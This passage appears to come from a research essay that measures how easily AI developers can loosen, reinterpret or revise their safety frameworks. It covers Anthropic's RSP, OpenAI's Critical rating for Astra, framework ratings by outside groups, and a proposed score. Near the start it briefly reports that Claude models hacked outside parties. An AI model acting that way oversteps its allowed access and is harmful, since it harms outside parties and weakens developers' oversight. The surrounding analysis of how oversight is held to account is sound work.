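The description of an event can also determine which rules apply to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists, among Nathan Calvin's complaints, a letter that Anthropic wrote to Congress after Claude models had hacked outside parties. The letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this description, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The wording mattered beyond public relations because Anthropic's risk reports must assess whether its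 models might pursue harmful goals, and an incident that the company attributes to misconfiguration would carry less weight in that assessment.

Detail can move from a policy to a document that is easier to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments". The Board has to approve changes to the RSP, but the RSP doesn't name anyone who has to approve changes to the Roadmap.

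Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. It shares the full Roadmap with all full-time employees, the Board and the Trust, publishes a redacted version, keeps the old versions online and promises to report missed goals. The company argues that public goals push different teams to cooperate on work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The argument has some merit, because a company that must keep every promise will promise only what it is sure to achieve. Goals can be more ambitious, but the company faces only embarrassment if it misses them.

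The difference is easy to overlook because the RSP's main table words the company's plans as promises. For instance, once models can automate research, Anthropic "will" complete "moonshot" projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. The governance and reporting sections don't require moonshot projects, so this is presumably a Roadmap goal.

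Constitutions routinely and legitimately leave detail to ordinary laws. A useful test is to ask what the higher text would still require if the lower one disappeared. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against weapons misuse, or equally robust ones, and that promise would still apply without the documents describing the details. The duty to maintain a Roadmap would also still apply, but only as a duty to have ambitious and achievable goals of some kind.

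**Duties performed late or not at all.** In 2024, Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by three days, or about 3 percent. xAI gave itself three months to replace its draft framework and took about six. Neither delay changed what the text required, but if a company is late every time and nobody objects, the later date becomes the deadline in practice.

**Exceptions.** Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include filters on dangerous exchanges, but Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters. A vaccine biologist, for example, may need answers that the filters would block. The policy mentions the exemptions and requires access controls, but it doesn't limit the number of exempt users, which could grow from ten laboratories to ten thousand customers without any change to the text. Anthropic is stricter about going ahead on the ground that competitors' models already pose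 similar risks, because the Board and the Trust must approve that decision.

**Disuse.** Anthropic can still run its quick tests of biological knowledge, but the results are no longer conclusive because its models now pass most of the tests. Unlike Canada's power over provincial laws, the tests lost their function because the technology advanced. Anthropic gave the tests' loss of function as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy, so disuse led to formal change.

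An unused provision may still be binding, because the conditions for using it may not have arisen. For example, Anthropic's duty to seek outside review of heavily redacted reports could not apply until a model passed the research threshold. A coder should record disuse only where those conditions arose and the company did not use the provision.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The strictest rule in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Those conditions had apparently arisen by the summer of 2026. When OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework that August, it had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating about two weeks later.

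OpenAI responded publicly by disclosing the rating and starting to rewrite the rules. Neither step settles whether it met the duty to halt. That depends on whether it had specified adequate safeguards before Astra reached the level. If so, it could continue without breaking the rule; otherwise, it should have stopped until it had specified them.

The words "specified" and "reaches" leave room for a lenient reading. A company can specify a safeguard by writing it down, which takes much less time than building and testing it. The framework also requires safeguards during development, which narrows this gap, but only if someone checks that they are adequate. On a strict reading of "reaches", the duty starts when OpenAI can no longer rule out the Critical level. On a lenient one, it starts when the company confirms the rating, so development could continue for weeks after the strict reading would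 have required a halt.

To judge the case, an outsider needs to know when the first internal warning came, when OpenAI specified the safeguards, and what training it did in between. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal any of this.

OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating while version 2 was still in force, although it had expected to update the framework first. Because this was an expectation rather than a promise, a coder should not record a breach. But it is a reason to watch how the company applies the old text while it drafts the new one, because staff may be tempted to treat a rule that is about to be removed as if it no longer applied.

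### Conduct stricter than the text

Companies also do more than their frameworks require. The clearest case is the six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November. In the essay announcing it, Amodei describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". These measures also include an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

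A rule binds its author only to the extent that the author would otherwise have acted differently. Suppose a framework requires a six-week delay. The rule accounts for all six weeks if the company would not otherwise have waited, but it has no effect if the company would have waited eight weeks anyway. Anthropic's RSP did not require the company's delay, so the policy presumably had no effect on it. The delay is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in November, but it doesn't show that the company would keep its commitments if a rule required a delay that its leaders opposed.

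The essay also contains a broader assurance. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and adds, in parentheses, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This comes close to the pledge that Anthropic removed from the RSP in February, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and it is not in the document that the Board approves and outsiders can check.

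Voluntary conduct can still become an expectation, and even a formal rule. Washington's successors turned his choice to serve only two terms into an expectation, and Congress and the states eventually wrote the limit into the Constitution. If Anthropic voluntarily delayed several models, including one it badly wanted to release, employees and competitors might come to expect such delays. One delay is not enough to establish a practice, and even a long-standing practice can end when someone has a strong enough reason to break it, as happened when Roosevelt took a third term.

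### Logging informal changes

A log of informal changes would need to list each event's date, the provision concerned, what the company did, the interpretation it offered, and how the event became public. The following table covers the cases above in a shorter form.

| Event | Form | Direction | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces tests named in its policy, 2024 | Narrower reading | Unclear | Conceded the ambiguity and removed it |
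| Anthropic finishes tests three days late, 2024 | Late duty | Looser | Reported it and lengthened the interval |
| xAI replaces its draft framework three months late, 2025 | Late duty | Looser | Published the new version |
| Anthropic attributes hacking incidents to misconfiguration, 2026 | Narrower reading | Looser | Walked the description back |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical, 2026 | Open: duty to halt | Unclear | Confirmed the rating and began a rewrite |
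| Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, 2026 | Stricter conduct | Tighter | Called its recent steps voluntary |

Conduct that is stricter than the rules require should be counted separately from conduct that falls short of them. If a company delays a model by six weeks and publishes a risk report six weeks late, the first delay doesn't offset the second, because holding back the model doesn't help the people who needed the report.

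The hardest entries to classify could be either a reinterpretation or a violation. The difference between the chess club's committee and its treasurer suggests a test. A company that publishes its reading before relying on it, and still applies it when the result is inconvenient, can reasonably claim to be interpreting its policy. If the company first offers the reading after someone complains, the coder should record a violation and note the defence.

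Companies could make such changes much easier to track by publishing the rulings of whoever interprets the framework. Anthropic's change log covers only new wording. This spring, the company clarified its threshold for automated research through a formal revision, which outsiders could read and criticise. The Responsible Scaling Officer might instead have adopted the same reading privately, which would have had the same effect on the company's duties without appearing in the log.

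The number of logged events also depends on how open a company is. Anthropic has more entries in the table than any other company partly because it reviewed itself in public, and a company that never did so would look better. Ranking developers by their number of entries would therefore penalise them for the openness that makes a log possible.

Comparing two independent sources of reports could give a rough estimate of how many departures from a framework both missed. Suppose an outside reviewer finds six departures and employees report eight, with four in common. The employees caught four of the reviewer's six, or two-thirds. If they also caught two-thirds of all departures, there were about twelve in total. The two lists contain ten different departures, so both sources missed about two. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if both sources notice the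 same obvious cases, which is likely here, but even a minimum would be useful.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's risk reports already contain something like a log. Each must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, decisions to use certain new models internally between reports, and missed Roadmap goals. Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy. A report may describe the company as it stood 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so if Anthropic suspended a safeguard the day after one report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

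Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. The reviewers assess whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". They could catch a late report or a missing approval, but they would probably pass a generous judgment that a model was below a threshold, as long as the right people had made it. The policy does not require the company to publish the findings.

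Outside reviewers of risk reports can look at the substance. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see the report with very few redactions, and they can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But they receive the report up to a week after the Board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer will already have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the reviews before the Board and the Trust see the report. For now, a reviewer can expose a doubtful reading but is usually too late to stop the decision that relied on it.

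Employees are better placed to notice a quiet change in how the company applies a rule. They can report suspected violations anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer, which matters if the officer's own interpretation is the problem. The Board receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. The public has much less access to this information. Even when Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it "may" give public notice under the policy but does not have to.

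Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could close part of this gap. Amodei proposed them earlier this autumn as the first step of a plan for pacing AI development, and now wants legislation to include them. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

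Such evaluators might be able to establish the sequence of events that a case like Astra's depends on, because they can see a warning when staff first raise it and ask what happened next. They could also compare how a company reads a rule in an easy case and in an expensive one. How much they see depends on the scope the company agrees to, whereas the law requires banks to let examiners in. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and outside the RSP, so it could narrow the evaluators' access without revising the policy.

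## Existing ratings of AI safety frameworks

The groups that publish ratings of AI safety frameworks work mostly from public documents, and give points or grades for features such as clear thresholds and outside review. A policy can therefore get a high grade even if its developer could drop it at short notice. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, may be able to watch a company apply its framework.

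### What goes into a rating

METR's comparison records which elements appear in each framework and gives no scores. It counts a provision for updates the same way whether changes require a board vote or the chief executive can make them alone.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Two concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three concern whether the company will follow it, and two concern whether outsiders can check. The paper appeared when only four companies had frameworks, and it grades only invented examples.

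One of the rubric's criteria is feasibility, or how difficult the commitments are to meet. A company could improve this grade by promising less. For example, Anthropic's framework became easier to follow when the company turned protection against the most capable state hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. A grader might then lower the grade for credibility, but the rubric has no weights for comparing that loss with the gain in feasibility.

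SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has rated companies since 2024. Its first ratings drew on everything a company had published, but it now scores only the framework, partly because large companies publish more. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance. A framework scores between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

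The median score for the twelve companies was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent. SaferAI's researchers say they chose a demanding standard because investors and regulators may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent.

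The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The four indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute, framework | Future of Life Institute, overall |
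|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI scores only the text of each framework, not whether the company follows it. It gave xAI 75 percent for its commitment to report publicly on risks, although SaferAI's researchers note that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the promised evaluation results. A company with careful internal practices and a thin document would score too low. The researchers accept both kinds of error, and argue that companies ought to write their internal practices down anyway.

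The Future of Life Institute gives more weight to conduct. Its experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also surveyed the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but for the first time xAI did not. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true.

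Alaga and colleagues would examine adherence most closely. Nine of their 21 indicators concern it, including whether the staff who implement the framework have enough money, time and independence from product teams. Outsiders can seldom judge this from published documents. One method the paper suggests is an audit, in which graders could see confidential information and speak to key staff.

### Whether a rating falls when a promise does

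Under one of the rubric's indicators, companies earn credit for continually reviewing and updating their frameworks. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but a company that keeps loosening its rules might earn the same credit as one that keeps tightening them. The indicator's more useful suggestion is that a framework should name points at which the company must update it before continuing development. OpenAI's framework includes such updates only as an expectation, not a requirement.

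SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed and scores new versions again, so a weaker promise can lower a company's score. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* followed two revisions in this way:

- **xAI, August 2025.** The draft from February had promised that outside testers would try to break the safeguards, and the new version dropped this. It also said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement in an emergency, where the draft had promised to do so immediately.
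- **Google DeepMind, September 2025.** The previous version had named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and the new one mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of progress, from the threshold for AI research, and let the company justify releases by comparing its risks with those of competitors.

These losses complicate the case for calling either revision a tightening, so a coder should record the changes in both directions.

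A score with 65 components can also hide the loss of an important one. SaferAI has a criterion for promising to halt development when safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic earned 50 percent on it for version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The criterion carries 20 percent of the weight in its subsection, which carries 65 percent of the weight in one of the four areas. Its contribution to Anthropic's total was therefore

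0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. SaferAI had finished its assessment before Anthropic removed its pledge in version 3.0. If Anthropic lost all credit for this criterion and nothing else changed, its score would fall from 34 to about 32 percent, and it would still rank second. A reader who cared mainly about whether Anthropic would stop when its safeguards fell behind would learn little from the total.

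The Future of Life Institute's experts considered version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommends that the company reverse it. The experts also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened commitments to pause. Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade, and the company's overall grade was C+, as in the previous edition. The experts praised other parts of the framework, such as its detailed thresholds and outside reviews, which may have offset the retreat's effect on the grade. But the index has no separate indicator for durability, so readers can't tell how large that effect was.

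Anthropic defends version 3.0 partly by arguing that rigid promises can distort a company's judgment of risk. SaferAI's researchers accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they think it is a greater problem if outsiders want to use the framework to hold the company to account. They also credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, and contrast this with the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind.

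### Coding what a framework requires, permits or encourages

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how much freedom a text leaves its author. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analyses version 2 of OpenAI's framework using affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible for particular people. For example, a football makes a game possible, but only for someone who can play and knows others who want to.

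The scheme has six codes. Three tables in the study apply them to clauses about OpenAI's decision-makers, with the following totals.

| Code | Meaning when applied to a policy | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Requires an action and leaves no way around it | 0 |
| Request | Calls for an action, but people can avoid it | 8 |
| Encourage | Makes an action more likely | 1 |
| Discourage | Makes an action less likely | 1 |
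| Refuse | Rules out an action and leaves no way around it | 1 |
| Allow | Leaves an action open | 2 |

The clause that lets OpenAI's leadership decide without its Safety Advisory Group, and denies the group any power to "filibuster", illustrates the procedure. The coding breaks down into five steps:

1. Choose a clause that affects how the company handles risk.
2. Choose one of three actors: the leadership, the advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
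3. Identify what the clause lets that actor do or prevents it from doing. For the leadership, the action is to skip the risk evaluations.
4. Choose the code. The clause neither pushes the leadership to skip the evaluations nor stops it, so the code is "allow".
5. Repeat for the other actors that the clause affects. For the advisory group, the action is to block a decision. The clause rules this out, so the code is "refuse".

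The same sentence therefore gives one actor freedom and takes it from another, which a checklist can miss. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for having a committee that advises on risk, the highest mark of any company on that criterion. It recorded the leadership's power to decide alone under a different criterion, on having staff who can challenge management, where OpenAI's 50 percent still tied for the highest mark.

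Coggins and colleagues found no clause in OpenAI's framework that demands action to reduce risk. The only "refuse" rating in the three tables applies to a restraint on the safety advisers, not the chief executive. The study also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk. The framework requests evaluations in three categories, requests research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the other eighteen.

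OpenAI has a partial answer to the criticism about coverage. It presents the framework as only one part of its safety work, and the study acknowledges that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for other problems, including bias and deception. But running those tests does not commit the company to repeating them for its next model.

The finding that the framework demands nothing is less informative than it sounds. One reason the study gives is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which cannot force anyone to act. By that reasoning, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording, and a promise to stop would get the same code as a promise to try.

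The three tables also omit the framework's strictest rule, the duty to halt development at the Critical level. If a rule without enforcement cannot be a "demand", this one would be a "request". The study gives the same label to a clause under which the advisory group will "strive" to recommend actions that disrupt the company as little as possible. That clause leaves OpenAI much more discretion than the duty to halt does.

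Coding the wording separately from its enforcement would solve this. The rule on halting development would then be coded as a demand with weak enforcement. Separate codes would also help when the law changes but a framework's text doesn't, as happened when California's SB 53 took effect.

Some of the study's codes are open to dispute. It concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, on the evidence that OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from version 2 because they had played no practical part in its work. A framework that doesn't mention medium capabilities seems to allow such releases rather than encourage them. The study also codes the clause on reversing decisions as a "request" for the board to intervene, although the clause says only that the board "may" reverse a decision where necessary.

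Coggins and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that they covered only one framework and three actors, and did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with its legal and political context. They also did not code OpenAI's clause on changing the framework. It would be worth applying the same five steps to that clause, because leaders who are allowed to rewrite the framework can remove any requirement in it.

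### How far raters agree

None of SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, or Coggins and colleagues reports a measure of agreement between raters. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two more checked the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but measuring reliability would require independent scores from before the discussion. SaferAI does publish its reasoning for all 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge individual scores. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or an average of As and Fs.

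Measuring agreement on the codes for OpenAI's framework would be simple, but the result would need care because "request" is so common. Suppose two coders each used the six codes in the proportions shown above and agreed on 10 of the 13 decisions, or 77 percent. Two people assigning codes at random in those proportions would agree about 42 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, would be

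(0.77 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.60

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked the frameworks of the five companies in the table in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swapped places. The rank correlation is 0.9, but the two ratings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI scored them almost equally. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, since other ratings also give credit for things such as safety research.

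### If the developer could withdraw the policy tomorrow

If a developer added one sentence to its framework reserving the right to withdraw the whole document at any time without notice, every other promise in it would become less reliable, but most ratings would hardly change.

| Rating | Credit for a demanding change procedure | Treatment of revisions | Credit for adherence | Effect of the new sentence |
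|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, as it gives no scores | Keeps old versions | None | None |
| Alaga and colleagues | No indicator | Rewards updating | Nine indicators | Up to the grader |
| SaferAI | Only incidental | Scores new versions again | None | Probably none |
| Future of Life Institute | No indicator | Up to the experts | Some | Up to the experts |
| Coggins and colleagues | Not coded | One version only | None | None in the existing codes |

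SaferAI gives credit for rules about changing a framework only incidentally, because none of its 65 criteria covers them. Anthropic earned some points for involving its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in policy changes, but under criteria about oversight in general. The new sentence would lower a company's score only if it also weakened a provision that SaferAI scores.

METR's *Published company policies* lists every version of Anthropic's policy. A rater could use this archive to check how long each promise lasted, which none of the ratings scores.

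A company without a published safety framework can get almost the same grade as one that has published one. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one, because its experts gave some credit for general commitments and dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published and revised a framework, received a D.

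## Combining procedure, reinterpretation and revision into one assessment

Existing ratings of safety frameworks give developers little credit for making their promises hard to withdraw. Since the early 1990s, economists and legal scholars have scored similar protections in central bank laws, limits that governments set on their own budgets, and company charters. They had to combine different kinds of obstacle into one number, which other researchers could then compare with what governments and companies did.

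### Central bank laws and the turnover of governors

Governments are often tempted to make the central bank finance their spending, which can cause inflation, so many countries have laws that limit the government's influence over the bank. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored these laws in up to 72 countries. They coded sixteen features from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent, and chose the weights they found most plausible. Limits on lending to the government count for 50 percent of the score, the governor's appointment, dismissal and term for 20 percent, control of monetary policy for 15 percent, and the bank's stated objectives for 15 percent.

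How often a central bank's governor changes is one sign of how independent the bank is in practice. Argentina's central bank scored 0.40 for legal independence, above the median of about a third, and the law gave its governor a four-year term. But by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average.

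Among industrial countries, higher legal scores were associated with lower inflation, mainly because of the lending limits. Among developing countries, the legal score had no clear relationship with inflation, but frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. The two groups had almost the same median legal score, so nobody could have told from the laws alone in which group they mattered.

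Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a governor who never resists the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover of all, with one change in 29 years, but the highest inflation among the industrial countries.

Combining the legal score with turnover raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual inflation from 0.19 to 0.25. But Cukierman and colleagues took the combined index's weights from regressions on inflation, so part of the improvement is circular. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) instead bases its weights on a survey of 87 people, mostly central bank governors and general counsels. This avoids the circularity, although governors may overvalue the protections they want.

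### Limits on government budgets

Many European governments have adopted numerical limits on their deficits, debts or spending. The European Commission's Fiscal Rule Strength Index scores each of these rules on five criteria: its legal basis, how freely the government can set or revise the target, who monitors it, what happens after a deviation, and how the rule handles shocks outside the government's control. According to a World Bank presentation, the index divides the points for each criterion by the maximum and averages the five results. A rule with full marks for its legal basis and half marks for everything else would score (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6.

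*When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2019) covers 51 national fiscal rules in EU countries from 1995 to 2015 and finds that governments complied about half the time. Compliance was significantly higher for rules set out in coalition agreements, even though a political commitment earns the fewest points for its legal basis. This doesn't show that coalition agreements bind governments more tightly, because the parties write these rules for themselves and may require only what they already intend to do.

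The EU's budget rules leave room for interpretation, which makes compliance hard to judge. The European Commission's *Compliance tracker* therefore compares each country's figures with the numerical limits and ignores any discretion the law allows. A government can comply with the law while breaking a numerical limit, and the difference between legal and numerical compliance shows how much it relied on that discretion.

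### Obstacles to removing a company's managers

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, scored American companies on how well their rules protect managers from removal. Their entrenchment index gives one point for each of six provisions:

- a staggered board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for amending the charter
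- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a "poison pill", which in practice stops a hostile bidder from buying a large stake
- "golden parachutes", which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

They chose these from a list of 24 because shareholders often voted against them, and gave them equal weight for simplicity. Companies with higher scores had lower market values relative to their assets, but *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents evidence against earlier studies of this kind.

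If the provisions protect managers, companies with high scores should be harder to take over. *Do Takeover Defenses Deter Takeovers?* (Karpoff et al., 2015) reports that a simple comparison shows no such pattern. But companies that expect a hostile bid have the most reason to adopt defences, which can hide the defences' effect. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that a score one standard deviation higher reduced the probability of a takeover within five years by 8.8 percent.

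*Which antitakeover provisions deter takeovers?* (Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly, 2022) found that only two of the index's six provisions, staggered boards and supermajority requirements for mergers, individually deterred takeovers in at least some tests. Golden parachutes made takeovers more likely, so the index counts them in the wrong direction. Having a poison pill made no difference, because almost any board can adopt one at short notice without asking shareholders. Limits on amending bylaws and charters didn't deter takeovers either, but the study didn't test whether they prevented amendments.

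### Three parts of a score for safety frameworks

No one has published a comparable measure of how hard it is for an AI developer to escape its safety framework. The measure proposed below has three parts, each scored from 0 (easy to escape) to 1 (hard to escape). Its weights are assumptions.

The first part is the formal procedure for a loosening that the chief executive wants. A coder answers five questions, and each yes is worth 0.2:

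- Must anyone besides the chief executive agree before the change takes effect?
- Is that person or body safe from dismissal by the chief executive?
- Must anyone outside the company agree?
- Must the company wait for a fixed period after publishing the change?
- Is the change clause harder to change than the rest of the framework?

If a framework offers several ways to weaken protections, such as an exception for competitors' behaviour, the coder scores the easiest one. The coder takes evidence from the framework, the company's charter and the law. On these questions, the RSP's change clause scores 0.4 because the Board must approve changes and most directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive. OpenAI's clause scores 0 because the chief executive can approve a change alone.

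The second part is resistance to reinterpretation. The coder lists the occasions on which a rule applied and following its strictest reasonable reading would have delayed the company or cost it money. The score is the share of those occasions on which the company followed that reading. The coder leaves out occasions when strict compliance would have had neither effect, because they don't test this resistance. Outright violations also lower the score, since outsiders often can't distinguish them from lenient readings. Evidence can come from risk reports, outside reviews, employees' complaints and the findings of embedded evaluators.

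The third part is the record of revision over a fixed period, such as the past two years, so that older frameworks don't score worse merely because they have had more time to change. The coder looks for each commitment of the old text in the new one and judges whether it is still at least as strong. The score is

1 − (weight of loosened commitments ÷ weight of all commitments in the old text)

Raters can weight commitments on a three-class scale like the one Tsebelis uses for amendments, with 1 point for minor commitments, 3 for significant ones and 9 for exceptional ones. Suppose a framework has eight minor commitments, one significant one and one exceptional one, which is a promise to halt development if safeguards fall behind. The weights total 20. If the company drops the promise to halt and tightens five minor rules, its score is 1 − 9/20, or 0.55. With equal weights it would be 0.90,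 and with weights of 1, 2 and 3 it would be 0.77. Because the choice of weights changes the score so much, raters should fix the weights in advance and publish the unweighted score too.

### Evidence on revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) already covers much of the third part, revision. It collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. It counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength of obligation, disclosure terms, or the consequences of a test result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations.

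The unweighted revision score follows directly from these counts. The table leaves out two small revisions by xAI. It also leaves out Naver's revision because only a summary of Naver's 2024 framework is public.

| Revision | Commitments in the old text | Loosened | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 0.36 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 41 | 30 | 0.27 |
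| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 0.48 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 0.78 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 0.60 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 0.50 |

The full texts give a much less favourable picture than the developers' own summaries. Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists five changes that loosened the policy and three that tightened it, while Zhu found 47 that loosened it and 10 that tightened it. So the near balance of loosening and tightening across Anthropic's whole log is poor evidence that the policy kept its strength.

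Other developers' summaries were also incomplete. For the eight revisions that came with a summary but no marked-up copy, the summaries did not show what had happened to 64 percent of the changed commitments. Under a more lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general kind of change, the figure was 30 percent. Under the stricter standard, the summaries missed 70 percent of the loosened commitments and 52 percent of the tightened ones.

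Some developers also replaced a file without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta published an altered copy of its February framework that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. A rater therefore has to keep dated copies of the files.

The counts give every commitment equal weight. One of Meta's eleven loosened commitments was its rule for models at the "high" risk level, which went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". One of Microsoft's nine was a promise to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, now every twelve. A coder using the weights above would probably put Meta's rule in the top class and Microsoft's promise in the lowest, so Meta's score would fall relative to Microsoft's.

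### Showing what is missing

When a country's law did not address some feature, Cukierman and colleagues spread that feature's weight over the others, as long as the remaining features carried at least 0.7 of the total weight. This assumes that the missing feature would have scored like the rest, which is risky when a company controls what outsiders can see. A developer with a poor record of applying its rules could raise its score by hiding that record.

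Reporting the score as a range avoids this. Suppose outsiders know of five occasions when following the rule went against the company's interests. The company followed the strict reading on three, departed from it on one, and released too little information to judge the fifth. Its score for reinterpretation runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If no occasion is public, the score runs from 0 to 1. A company can narrow its range by disclosing more, and it can never raise the lower end through secrecy.

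For the RSP, the procedure scores 0.4 and the version 3.0 rewrite scores 0.19 before weighting. The public record has too few occasions when the rules were burdensome to follow to narrow the range for reinterpretation much. A single figure for the RSP published today would therefore include a guess for one of its three components.

### Averaging the parts or taking the weakest

Suppose framework A has four of the five procedural obstacles, its developer followed the strict reading on two of the ten occasions when doing so was against its interests, and its commitments kept 80 percent of their weight through the latest revision. Framework A then scores 0.8 for procedure, 0.2 for reinterpretation and 0.8 for revision. Framework B scores 0.6 on all three.

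| Way of combining the parts | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weakest part | lowest of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An average lets strength in one part offset weakness in another. That makes sense for the steps within an amendment procedure, because a proposal must pass all of them. But a developer can escape a commitment through a single weakness. The developer of framework A would have trouble changing the text, but it has little reason to try because it can reinterpret the text instead. Its good revision record may even result from its lax interpretation, so an average would give it a higher score for not revising a text that it doesn't follow.

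The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, but not enough. A framework that scored 1, 0.3 and 1 would have a geometric mean of 0.67 and rank above B, even though its developer could usually escape its rules through reinterpretation. If a developer needs only one route to escape, the lowest score is the best summary.

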